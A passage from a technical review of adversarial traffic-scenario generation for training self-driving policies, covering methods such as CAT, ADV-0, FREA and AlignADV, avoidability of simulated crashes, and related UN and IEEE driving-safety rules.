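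Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a personal reward for the adversary when it keeps to its own path, but the total reward they give for it includes only the crash outcomes. Their evidence is a fall in the ego car's reward over 100 simulated runs, which is a less direct measure than the crash rate. Their scheme has fewer numbers to choose than the damage cost in the previous section, but it treats a gentle bump and a high-speed collision alike.

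### Selecting trajectories from a traffic model

The second family of methods searches for dangerous behaviour among realistic behaviours, whereas reinforcement learning starts with arbitrary behaviour and uses rewards to make it realistic. Its main component is a motion-prediction model, a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Given a map and the cars' recent movements, the model predicts several trajectories that a car might follow next, each with a probability.

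Zhang and Li (2023), in *CAT*, used such a model to turn recorded scenes into dangerous ones. They broke the problem into a product of ordinary prediction problems. The idea follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(Y\mid \text{crash}, X)\;\propto\;P(Y\mid X)\times P(\text{crash}\mid Y,X)$$

$X$ is the scene so far and $Y$ is a trajectory for the adversary. The first factor on the right is how likely the trajectory is in ordinary traffic, and the second is how likely it is to cause a crash with the ego car. CAT selects the trajectory with the highest product. In an invented example with three candidates:

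| Candidate | Likelihood in traffic | Chance of a crash | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Cuts in | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Cuts in and brakes to a standstill | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

CAT would select the plain cut-in. The last candidate is three times as likely to cause a crash, but four times as rare.

The chance of a crash depends on where the ego car will be, so the algorithm needs an estimate of the car's path. In the test procedure that CAT introduced, the ego car first drives through the unaltered scene, and the generator then uses that path as its estimate. Zhang and Li repeat the selection as the driving policy learns, so that the chosen trajectories match its current behavior.

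### ADV-0's rule

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the ADV-0 paper, keeps the motion-prediction model but replaces the chance of a crash with the ego car's return. Let $J(Y)$ be the ego car's expected return when the adversary follows trajectory $Y$. A low $J$ means a successful attack.

The derivation begins with a threshold: an attack counts as a success if $J(Y)$ falls below it. The ideal adversary would make success as likely as possible while staying close to normal traffic. But nearly all trajectories fail that test, and a yes-or-no result doesn't reveal which failures came close. ADV-0 therefore uses the return itself, and looks for the probability distribution $P$ over trajectories that maximizes

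$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}[-J(Y)]\;-\;\tau\sum_Y P(Y)\ln\frac{P(Y)}{P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the adversary drives exactly like normal traffic and grows as the adversary favours movements that are rare in normal traffic. $\tau$, which the paper calls the temperature, sets the size of the penalty for unusual driving.

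Putting both parts under one sum gives

$$-\tau\sum_Y P(Y)\ln\frac{P(Y)}{P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}}$$

The denominator isn't yet a probability distribution, because its values needn't add up to 1. Let $Z$ be their total, and let $P^*$ be the denominator divided by $Z$. The expression then equals $\tau\ln Z$ minus $\tau$ times the divergence between $P$ and $P^*$. The adversary can't change $Z$, and a divergence is never negative, so the best it can do is make the divergence zero by choosing $P=P^*$:

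$$P^*(Y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J(Y)}{\tau}\right)$$

So the probability of selecting a trajectory is proportional to its likelihood in traffic times $\exp(-J/\tau)$. CAT uses the same product with a different second factor.

Suppose the traffic model generates three trajectories and assigns them equal probability. The returns below are invented, and a return of 1 means a perfect drive.

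| Candidate | Ego car's return | Selected at τ = 0.1 | Selected at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.9 | 1% | 32% |
| Edges out, so that the ego car stops and waits | 0.6 | 27% | 34% |
| Cuts in, and the ego car hits it | 0.5 | 72% | 34% |

At τ = 0.1, the first candidate has weight $e^{-9}$, or about 0.00012, and the third has weight $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. At τ = 5, the weights are nearly equal, so the selection is almost random. As τ approaches zero, the rule always takes the third candidate.

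Likelihood can change which candidate the rule selects most often. If the three candidates had traffic likelihoods of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, then at τ = 0.1 the rule would select them about 28%, 56% and 17% of the time. The crash is the worst outcome for the ego car, but the rule would select it less often than the car edging out, which is nine times as likely in this example.

In practice, ADV-0 draws 32 candidate movements from the traffic model and selects one at random, using the weights $\exp(-J/\tau)$. The weights don't need a separate factor for likelihood because the model already generates common movements more often.

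In the paper's experiments, a τ of 0.1 worked best. With τ near zero, the attacks were probably too strong for a policy at the start of its training, and at 5 they were too weak to expose its faults consistently. A value of 0.1 won't necessarily suit another system, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Average returns in those experiments are around 40 to 50. Unless the software rescales them first, there would be almost no randomness in the selection, because a candidate with a return one point lower would be about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen.

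### Estimating the return cheaply

Simulating all 32 candidates in every scene would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates their returns with geometry. For each scene, it stores the ego car's five most recent trajectories. It compares each candidate with each stored trajectory, checking whether the outlines of the two cars ever overlap and adding up progress, penalties and bonuses. The estimate is the average over the stored trajectories. If the ego car has never driven in the scene, one drive in replayed traffic supplies the first trajectory.

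A stored trajectory can't swerve to avoid a new candidate, so the estimate has the same fault as tests against a replayed ego car. To measure how much this matters, ADV-0 ran 12,800 full simulations with an ego car that could react. The estimate picked the most harmful of the 32 candidates 61% of the time and ranked it in the top four 84% of the time. The ego car's average return was 29.9 under the attacks the estimate picked, compared with 27.6 under the most harmful ones. For most training purposes, that difference is probably small enough to accept in order to avoid running 32 simulations per scene.

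### Updating the generator

A fixed traffic model becomes less useful as the driving policy improves. Once the ego car can handle every cut-in the model tends to generate, its remaining weaknesses lie in movements the model almost never generates. ADV-0 therefore adjusts the model, now called the generator, to produce harmful trajectories more often. It uses preference learning, which chatbot developers use to train models on pairs of better and worse answers.

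The steps are as follows:

1. The generator proposes trajectories for a scene.
2. The geometric estimate gives each one a return, based on the ego car's latest behaviour.
3. The software forms pairs in which the preferred trajectory $Y_w$ gives the ego car a lower return than the other, $Y_l$. It discards pairs whose returns differ by less than 5 points or whose paths are too similar.
4. It changes the generator's parameters to make $Y_w$ more likely relative to $Y_l$.

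The last step minimizes this loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$-\ln\,\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\ln\frac{G(Y_w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w)}-\ln\frac{G(Y_l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

$G$ is the probability the current generator assigns to a trajectory, and $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the trajectory's probability under the original traffic model, which stays frozen. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

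The formula comes from the rule for $P^*$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $-J(Y)=\tau\ln\frac{P^*(Y)}{P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)}+\tau\ln Z$. Subtracting this equation for $Y_l$ from the same equation for $Y_w$ cancels the total $Z$ and leaves the expression inside $\sigma$ on the right, with $P^*$ in place of $G$. So a generator can approach the ideal adversary by learning from comparisons alone, without computing $Z$.

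In the example, let $Y_w$ be the cut-in that ends in a crash and $Y_l$ the car that stays in its lane. The 5-point minimum belongs to a different scale and doesn't apply here. Before training, the generator equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If an update makes the cut-in 1.5 times as likely as before and staying in lane half as likely, the loss falls to 0.640 with τ = 0.1. More updates in the same direction lower it further. At the ideal adversary, the ratio of the cut-in's probability to that of staying in lane is $e^{4}$, or about 55, times its starting value, which matches the 72% and 1% in the table.

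The adjusted generator was modestly stronger. Policies trained against the unadjusted generator had an average return of 41.0 against it and 39.0 against the adjusted one. The adjusted generator's trajectories were also less likely under the traffic model, as expected from a search for rarer weaknesses, but their score on a separate penalty for unnatural movement was similar.

### Why low returns include stalling and intimidation

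An adversary meant to lower the ego car's return can interfere with anything that earns the car points. In the ADV-0 experiments, the ego car earns one point per metre of progress and 10 for reaching its destination, and loses 10 for a collision or leaving the road. It also earns a small bonus for speed, which the following example leaves out.

On a 40-metre route, an uneventful drive returns 50, and a crash after 35 metres returns 35 − 10 = 25. If the adversary pulls into a junction and the ego car stops after 10 metres and never moves again, the return is 10. The stall is therefore a better attack than the late crash, even though there is no collision. A crash after 10 metres would be better still, with a return of 0. An adversary rewarded only for collisions would get no credit for the stall and would choose the late crash over it.

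When the penalty for a crash is only 10 points, an adversary can often do more harm by blocking progress than by causing a crash. Fan and colleagues objected to this behaviour, but it is useful to engineers who want to test how the policy copes with intimidation.

The same simulations with a reacting ego car allow a direct comparison of selection rules:

| Selection rule | Ego car's return | Crash rate | Failures without a collision |
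|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| Most likely to collide | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| Lowest estimated return | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| Lowest return after simulating all 32 | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

Selecting by return led to slightly fewer crashes but more than doubled the other failures, from 8% to 21%. The ADV-0 paper illustrates one case of intimidation, in which the adversary interrupts an ego car that is driving straight. The ego car leaves the middle of its lane to avoid a crash and then makes no further progress.

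This intimidation is limited, though, because ADV-0 chooses the whole trajectory before the drive begins, and the adversary follows it regardless of what the ego car does. Human drivers who intimidate others respond to what the other car does. A tailgater closes up again when the car ahead gains some distance, and a driver who blocks a lane change has to match the other car's speed. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can respond this way because it chooses a new action at every step.

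### Gradient, diffusion and language-model methods

KING, a method from 2022, uses calculus to adjust an existing trajectory for the adversary. Its simple vehicle model uses smooth formulas to turn steering and acceleration into positions, so the software can calculate how a slight change to any of these inputs would alter the distance to the ego car. It then changes all the inputs in the direction that brings the cars closer and repeats the calculation.

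For example, suppose the adversary will reach the crossing point after 3 seconds, too late to hit the ego car, and will miss it by 2 metres. Each extra 0.1 metres per second squared of acceleration carries the adversary 0.45 metres further in that time, so about 0.44 metres per second squared more is enough. The method finds such corrections quickly, but it needs a simulator made of smooth formulas, and most physics simulators don't allow this kind of calculation. Bringing two cars closer together is also a narrower goal than lowering the ego car's return.

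Diffusion models, such as DiffScene, generate trajectories by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time until a realistic movement remains. An engineer can push the trajectory towards danger at each step, so the model can produce movements that are not in a fixed list of candidates. Each trajectory takes many steps, so generating it takes a lot of computing time.

Language models can contribute at an earlier stage, as in LLM-Attacker. For example, a model could read a description of a crash and suggest which car in a scene should be hostile and what it should attempt. Another program would still have to calculate the car's movement, since the model may describe a plausible-sounding cut-in that no car can perform.

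### Choosing a method

The ADV-0 researchers ran several kinds of adversary on the same recorded scenes, against a policy that had trained only in normal traffic.

| Adversary | Method | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Bends a car's path to intercept the ego car | 69.6% |
| ADV-0 | Selects by return, with an adjusted generator | 40.7% |
| CAT | Selects by chance of a crash | 36.8% |
| AdvTrajOpt | Uses gradients to shift points along a path | 29.0% |
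| KING | Uses gradients through a vehicle model | 21.3% |
| None | Log replay | 16.8% |
| GOOSE | Reinforcement learning that reshapes a curved path | 13.9% |

The hand-written adversary has by far the highest crash rate, but it heads straight for the ego car and ignores how people drive, so adversaries shouldn't be chosen by crash rate alone. GOOSE did worse than having no adversary, but the researchers had to adapt their competitors' software to their own test, so its result doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails in general. They also report that an ordinary reinforcement-learning adversary failed when it had to learn from scratch to produce whole trajectories in recorded traffic. Doreste and colleagues gave their adversary a much easier task, with five actions, two cars and a competent policy to start from.

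Trajectory selection is the natural choice for a team that already has recorded scenes and wants variety. CAT is the simpler version and suits a search for collisions. ADV-0's rule is worth the extra work if stalling and leaving the road also count as failures, or if training goes on so long that a fixed traffic model no longer challenges the policy. A hand-written adversary takes little effort to build and is a useful first check, because a policy that fails against it may not need a more sophisticated one yet. Gradient methods are best for finding how small a change would turn a near miss into a crash.

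Reinforcement learning is the better choice for behaviour that depends on what the ego car does next, such as tailgating or blocking. It would also suit the driver specified in the previous section, who cuts in and then brakes, because that driver has to judge when the gap is small enough to enter and whether the ego car has already begun to slow down. If the adversary started as a copy of a competent driving policy, it would not have to learn to steer. Its reward function should also reward ordinary good driving, and the engineers should watch a sample of its drives for tricks like PAIN's circling before relying on its crash rate.

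## Keeping the crashes avoidable

A crash teaches a driving policy something only if a different action would have ended better. Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to above-average returns more likely and the others less likely. In a simple version, each change to the policy's parameters is proportional to

$$(G-\bar G)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $G$ is the return after the ego car took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar G$ is the average return from that state. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters $\theta$ to make $a$ more likely.

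Suppose the ego car in the motorway example brakes in half the drives where the adversary cuts in. Braking returns 14 and carrying on returns −96, so the average is −41. Braking scores 55 above the average and carrying on 55 below it, so training shifts the policy towards braking. If the adversary leaves so little room that both actions return −96, the average is also −96. Neither action scores better than the average, so training doesn't shift the policy towards either.

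In practice, the algorithm estimates the average from a limited number of drives, and errors in the estimate move the parameters in random directions. Unavoidable crashes therefore only add noise, as uneventful driving does in Liu and Feng's argument.

The ego car might still raise its return by acting much earlier, for example by driving very slowly or staying far from other road users. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) argues that unavoidable crashes push policies towards this overcaution.

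This assumes a flat penalty for crashing. If the penalty grows with the speed of impact, even an unavoidable crash can teach the policy to brake. Suppose a car cuts in 8 metres ahead of the ego car, travelling 10 metres per second slower. If the ego car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds, it still hits the other car, but at 5.3 metres per second instead of 10.

### Possible, plausible and avoidable

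Engineers can ask three questions about an adversary's behaviour, and the answers often differ: whether a real car could do it, whether a human driver might do it, and whether the ego car could avoid the crash.

| Adversary's behaviour | Physically possible? | Plausible for a human? | Avoidable by the ego car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes lane in one second | No | No | Often |
| Cuts in 12 metres ahead at equal speed, then brakes at 6 m/s² | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the ego car brakes hard within a second |
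| Drives slowly against the traffic, visible from 300 metres | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Swerves out of the oncoming lane at the last moment | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Runs into the back of the ego car in a stationary queue | Yes | Yes | No |

Papers don't always separate these questions. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) call a trajectory feasible if it complies with the map, so that the adversary doesn't leave the road or drive through a building. Their generator ranks every feasible trajectory above every infeasible one, then ranks the feasible ones by danger and realism. This is sensible, since a path through a building is useless however dangerous it is. But these criteria cover only the adversary's driving, and a trajectory can be feasible and realistic while leaving the ego car no way to avoid a crash. CAT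 and ADV-0 have the same gap, because their preference for movements that are common in traffic tests only whether the adversary's driving is plausible.

Mei and colleagues define avoidability from the ego car's side:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi,\phi)\;\ge\;\delta$$

$\phi$ is a traffic scene with the adversary in it, $\Pi$ is the set of all possible driving policies, and $\delta$ is the lowest return that counts as safe. A scene passes if at least one policy in $\Pi$ can get a return of at least $\delta$ in it. The adversary should look for the scene that is worst for the current policy among those that pass.

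Nobody can try every possible driving policy, so engineers use a reference driver to judge whether a crash was avoidable, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose. In one set of simulated frontal cut-in crashes, an idealised driver avoided every crash, while two reference drivers avoided 38.5% and 81.8%.

### How much room a cut-in must leave

For a simple cut-in, one formula separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. Suppose a slower car moves into the ego car's lane and keeps its speed. Let $d$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed, $\rho$ the ego car's reaction time and $b$ its braking deceleration.

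During the reaction time, the gap shrinks by $v\rho$. The ego car then needs $v/b$ seconds of braking to match the other car's speed. The closing speed falls steadily from $v$ to zero in that time, so its average is $v/2$, and the gap shrinks by another $v^2/2b$. The ego car avoids contact if

$$d \;>\; v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Dividing by $v$ turns the gap into a time to collision:

$$\text{time to collision} \;>\; \rho+\frac{v}{2b}$$

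With a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the threshold is 0.35 + 10/12, or about 1.18 seconds. At that closing speed it corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The formula also gives the braking that other gaps would need:

| Gap | Time to collision | Braking needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.5 s | 4.3 m/s² | Avoidable with firm braking |
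| 12 m | 1.2 s | 5.9 m/s² | Just above the threshold |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | 7.7 m/s² | Below the threshold, but avoidable on a dry road |
| 8 m | 0.8 s | 11.1 m/s² | Beyond the grip of ordinary tyres |

On a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at only about 3.9 metres per second squared, which raises the necessary gap to 16.2 metres. The 15-metre cut-in in the table would then end in a crash.

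The formula also ignores steering. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds, or 1.24 seconds with the reaction time, however fast the cars are closing. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, swerving is no better than braking. At 20 metres per second, braking needs 2.0 seconds, so swerving could avoid some crashes that braking couldn't, provided the next lane is empty. A filter that considers only braking will wrongly reject some scenes where the car could have swerved.

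### What UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the same formula, with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a constant of 0.35 seconds. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 km/h on divided roads closed to pedestrians. Such a system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if the time to collision exceeds the formula's threshold when that car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

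The duty also requires that the intruding car keep its lower speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the intrusion. The system therefore has at least 1.07 seconds from the first visible movement before it needs to brake at the full 6 metres per second squared. The duty does not cover an adversary that jumps into the lane without warning, even if it leaves a gap of 12 metres.

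The adversary specified earlier, which cuts in and then brakes, also falls outside that rule because it changes speed. Another rule requires the system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in closer than the minimum following distance. The minimum is 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, and at higher speeds each country's own rules apply. A cut-in 12 metres ahead at 90 km/h leaves a gap of less than half a second, which is almost certainly closer than those rules allow.

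A developer still can't ignore such attacks, since the regulation also imposes a general duty to avoid any collision that the system can safely avoid without causing another. The last condition matters when a tailgater is close behind, because braking hard to prevent one crash may cause another. The regulation also describes a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not prevent a crash. In the example, such braking would be enough with the 15-metre gap but not with the 12-metre gap.

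Newer rules for fully automated driving use a more general standard. A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that they require automated driving to match or exceed that of a competent human driver. A proposed change to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply that standard if they explain their method, and would treat no approach as better by default. Two manufacturers could then classify the same crash differently.

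GRVA (2026), the UN working party on automated vehicles, lists the rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft of Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it counts as adopted when that period ends, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the new framework to enter into force in about a month.

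### What a car may assume about other drivers

Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on what the ego car expects other drivers to do. A car that prepared for every physically possible movement could hardly join a motorway, because any nearby car might swerve into it.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, turns such expectations into distances. Each car must keep far enough back to stop safely if the car in front brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. Leaving out a term for the ego car speeding up during its reaction time, the distance is

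$$d_{\text{safe}}=v_{\text{ego}}\,\rho+\frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{front}}^2}{2a}$$

The first two terms add up to the distance the ego car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the car in front travels. Here $a$ is the hardest braking expected from the car in front, and $b$ is the braking the ego car can reliably achieve. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and the reaction time is 0.35 seconds. If $a$ and $b$ are both 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 8.75 metres. If the car in front might brake at 8 instead, the safe distance rises to 21.8 metres.

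The adversary specified earlier starts 5 to 30 metres ahead of the ego car at the same speed and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A reference driver with the UN formula's values can avoid a crash if the gap is at least 8.75 metres when the braking starts. One that reacts equally fast but brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs only about 1.5 metres. A driver that also brakes at 8 but takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 24.5 metres. The same set of attacks can therefore be almost entirely avoidable or mostly unavoidable, depending on the reference driver, so engineers should report the reaction time and braking they assumed.

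IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how fast they might drive, how hard they might brake and how long they might take to respond. It leaves developers to choose the values.

Neither Responsibility-Sensitive Safety nor the IEEE standard clearly includes or excludes malicious driving. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the safe following distance depends on how hard the car in front brakes, whatever the driver's motive. The model therefore covers a brake check at 6 metres per second squared if $a$, the hardest braking assumed for the car in front, is at least 6. A driver who cuts in recklessly is responsible for the lost safety distance, but the ego car must still brake, and must avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another.

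Under IEEE 2846, much depends on which behaviour counts as reasonably foreseeable. Brake-checking is hard to exclude, since 42% of drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey admitted to it. Ramming is more debatable, since only 3% admitted to bumping another car on purpose. The sensible reading is that developers should plan for common hostile manoeuvres but can't promise that a car will escape someone determined to hit it.

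When engineers choose crashes for training, fault is a poor guide to whether the self-driving car could have avoided them. A hostile driver may be entirely at fault for a crash that a better driving policy would have prevented, and the passengers are hurt whoever is to blame.

### Limiting the adversary's speed and acceleration

The easiest safeguard is to limit how the adversary may drive. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) criticised an earlier adversary that had no such limits and approached its target from behind at high speed. A crash caused this way is very hard to avoid and doesn't necessarily expose a weakness in the policy under test.

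Their own adversary drives ahead of the ego car on a straight motorway and controls only its own speed. It can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, and in the strictest setting its speed stays between 17 and 30 metres per second. Its reward grows as the time gap between the cars shrinks. Each drive uses a random friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.0 and lasts five minutes or until a crash.

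Kuutti and colleagues tested two policies designed to follow two seconds behind the car ahead, one trained by imitating other driving and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither had crashed in ten hours of scripted tests, and the imitation policy had looked slightly safer because it never came as close to the car ahead. Against the adversary, the imitation policy crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 drives, while the reinforcement learning policy crashed 16 times.

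The adversary exploited a specific fault in the imitation policy, which accelerated whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even if the car ahead was already slowing down. The adversary would let the policy's car build up speed and then brake hard in front of it. These crashes seem to have been largely avoidable, since the other policy hardly ever crashed against an adversary with the same limits.

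The crashes stayed avoidable partly because the test's layout never let the adversary cut in, so the ego car always chose its own following distance. Suppose the same limits applied to an adversary that could change lanes, and it moved in 8 metres ahead of the ego car at a steady 17 metres per second. If the ego car were travelling at 27 metres per second, both speeds would be within the strictest range and the adversary's acceleration would be zero, yet the ego car would have to brake at 11.1 metres per second squared. Limits on the adversary's own movements can't rule this out, because the danger depends on both the gap and the closing speed.

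### Keeping the ego car inside a feasible region

FREA, a method from 2024, sets its limit on the situation that the adversary creates. It uses a feasible region, which is the set of states from which the ego car still has some way to avoid a crash. In simplified form, engineers can define the region through a value that refers to itself:

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\;\min_{a}V(s')\Big\}$$

$h(s)$ is positive if the cars are touching in state $s$ and negative otherwise, and $s'$ is the state that follows if the ego car takes action $a$. $V(s)$ is therefore the largest value $h$ reaches on the ego car's best available path. If $V(s)$ is negative, at least one sequence of actions avoids a crash.

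FREA uses previously collected driving data to estimate the largest set of states from which the ego car can still avoid a crash. It then trains the adversary with a reward that depends on this set. The adversary can drive aggressively against the ego car within these states, but the reward discourages it from forcing the ego car out of them.

The estimate has to account for the ego car's reaction time, as the cut-in example shows. With braking of 8 metres per second squared and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the ego car needs at least 6.25 metres if it brakes immediately, so a gap of 8 metres is inside the region. After 0.35 seconds without braking, only 4.5 metres remain and the crash is unavoidable. A region that ignores reaction time would include attacks that no real system could escape. The estimate also requires an assumption about the adversary's next movements, because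 $s'$ depends on both cars. It may be unreliable in the rare situations that an adversary seeks out, because the data contain few examples of them.

Mei and colleagues object that methods like FREA don't use closed-loop training to tune the generator on whether the ego car can escape. FREA's feasible region does describe the ego car's options, so their objection is best read as being about the training procedure.

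### Tuning the generator on avoidable crashes

AlignADV, the framework that Mei and colleagues introduce, changes the traffic model itself so that it rarely proposes unavoidable crashes. It works as follows:

1. A motion-prediction model proposes 32 trajectories for the adversary in each recorded scene.
2. A rule-based reference driver takes over the ego car and drives through the scene once for each trajectory.
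3. A trajectory counts as avoidable if the reference driver doesn't crash and covers at least 85% of its route.
4. The software pairs an avoidable trajectory with an unavoidable one from the same scene and marks the avoidable one as preferred.
5. It adjusts the model to make the preferred trajectories more likely.

The route requirement in step 3 stops the driver from passing by parking. If all the trajectories in a scene are avoidable, the software skips the scene. If none are, it ranks trajectories higher when the reference driver gets further before the crash.

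Step 5 of AlignADV uses the same preference loss as ADV-0, but the preferred trajectory is the one that the reference driver survives rather than the one that gives the ego car a lower return. When AlignADV later attacks the policy, it selects trajectories by CAT's rule.

The number of unavoidable trajectories fell from 606 before tuning to 20 afterwards, raising the avoidable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. These figures imply about 15,360 trajectories in total, which matches 32 for each of the experiment's 480 scenes. Some of those scenes presumably also supplied the pairs for tuning, so the reduction might be smaller in unfamiliar traffic.

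Tuning doesn't appear to have made the model harmless. This was a risk because the pairs reward only avoidability, and the easiest way to achieve that is to stay away from the ego car. But the mean minimum time to collision was 0.582 seconds before tuning and 0.577 afterwards, and the trajectories in each scene remained about as varied.

A minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds is consistent with the 1.18-second threshold for cut-ins, because the threshold applies at the moment the other car cuts in. If the car behind then brakes just hard enough to avoid contact, its time to collision keeps falling until the two cars' speeds match.

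### Did avoidable crashes produce a better policy?

Mei and colleagues trained policies in three kinds of traffic, using 382 scenes for training and 98 for testing. In the table, ± shows the spread across repeated training runs.

| Traffic during training | Crash rate in normal traffic | Crash rate against an adversary | Route completion in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 73.69% |
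| Unconstrained adversary (CAT) | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 75.73% |
| Avoidable crashes only | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 77.84% |

These results are for the new generator alone, without AlignADV's method of choosing training scenes. Training on avoidable crashes gave the best result in every column, but the improvement over training against the unconstrained adversary is small. In normal traffic, the crash rates differ by 1.16 percentage points, or about one scene in 98. The spreads overlap in normal traffic, and they overlap slightly against an adversary as well.

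AlignADV's generator also seemed to speed up training. The policy's crash rate fell below 16% after 692,842 simulation steps, compared with 950,002 when it trained against the unconstrained adversary. However, the policy trained against the unconstrained adversary had a final average crash rate of 15.95%, just under the threshold, after about a million steps. With a 17% threshold, the difference might have been much smaller.

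The comparison with log replay suggests that the harm from unavoidable crashes shouldn't be overstated. Training against the unconstrained adversary still gave better results than log replay in every column. In both crash-rate columns, that improvement was larger than the further gain from using AlignADV's generator. The policy trained against the unconstrained adversary also completed more of its route in normal traffic than the log-replay policy, which suggests it hadn't become severely overcautious. This may be because few trajectories were unavoidable, as only about 4% of the original model's proposals failed the avoidability test. The share may have been higher among the attacks CAT's rule selected, since the rule favours likely crashes. Even so, a team without time to build an avoidability filter probably shouldn't give up on adversarial training.

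A more basic problem is that the reference driver could read the other cars' future positions from the simulator. It compared them with its own predicted path and responded before a real driver would have seen anything unusual. When the car cuts in 8 metres ahead and is 10 metres per second slower, a driver who first sees the danger at that moment can't brake hard enough. A driver who knew about it two seconds earlier could match the car's speed by braking at 5 metres per second squared, and AlignADV would count the crash as avoidable. Some of the 99.87% may therefore be avoidable only with advance knowledge of the other cars' movements.

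The test can also be too strict. The reference driver brakes for threats ahead or to the side and accelerates away from threats behind if the road is clear. It never swerves into another lane, so it fails some scenes that a car could escape by steering.

Engineers could fix both faults by limiting the reference driver to the ego car's own observations, giving it a stated reaction time and letting it steer. For AlignADV's experiment, that would mean rerunning about 15,000 short simulations and counting how many of the supposedly avoidable crashes are still avoidable.

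## Training the driving policy against the adversary

A finished adversary exposes the weaknesses of one version of the driving policy. Training changes the policy, so a new round of attacks has to look for whatever weaknesses remain. The usual procedure is to let the two sides take turns:

1. Train a base policy in normal traffic until it can drive.
2. Freeze its parameters.
3. Update the adversary against the frozen policy.
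4. Freeze the adversary.
5. Update the driving policy in a mixture of hostile and normal traffic.
6. Test the new policy in normal traffic, on scenes outside its training set.
7. Go back to step 2. Stop when the adversary finds few new avoidable crashes, or when results in normal traffic start to get worse.

Freezing one side keeps the learning signal clear. If both sides learned at once, the ego car's return could fall because its last change was bad or because the adversary had improved, and the learning algorithm couldn't distinguish between these causes.

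Training the base policy takes time, but an untrained car crashes on its own, so an adversary would learn little by attacking it. A team may already have a suitable base policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the ADV-0 paper, started from two existing trajectory planners and trained them further against its adversary. The planners' crash rates fell from 36% to 26% and from 40% to 31%.

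Updating the adversary can take more computation than any other step. *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) trained a reinforcement-learning adversary for 10 million simulation steps to attack one fixed policy. ADV-0's update needs less computation because it estimates returns with geometry. AlignADV, the framework that filters out unavoidable crashes, avoids updates during training by tuning its traffic model once beforehand. It then only picks trajectories to suit the policy's latest behaviour.

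Updating the adversary during training seems to reduce crashes only slightly. In the ADV-0 experiments, policies crashed in 24.0% of drives when their adversary kept learning and 25.8% when it didn't, averaged over five kinds of traffic. A first version of a training system could reasonably skip these updates.

The length of each turn is another trade-off. A long turn lets the driving policy learn more, but it may also overfit to one frozen adversary. Short turns keep the attacks up to date, but neither side learns much before its opponent changes.

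Testing takes less compute than training, but measuring the crash rate accurately requires many drives. If the true crash rate is 15%, a test of 100 drives can easily give a rate anywhere from 8% to 22%, so a small rise between two rounds may be due to chance.

### How much hostile traffic to include, and when

At the start of each drive, AlignADV picks a scene and decides at random whether to generate a new attack in it. With the settings that Mei and colleagues published, the chance of a new attack is

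$$\min\left(0.9,\;1.8\,\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

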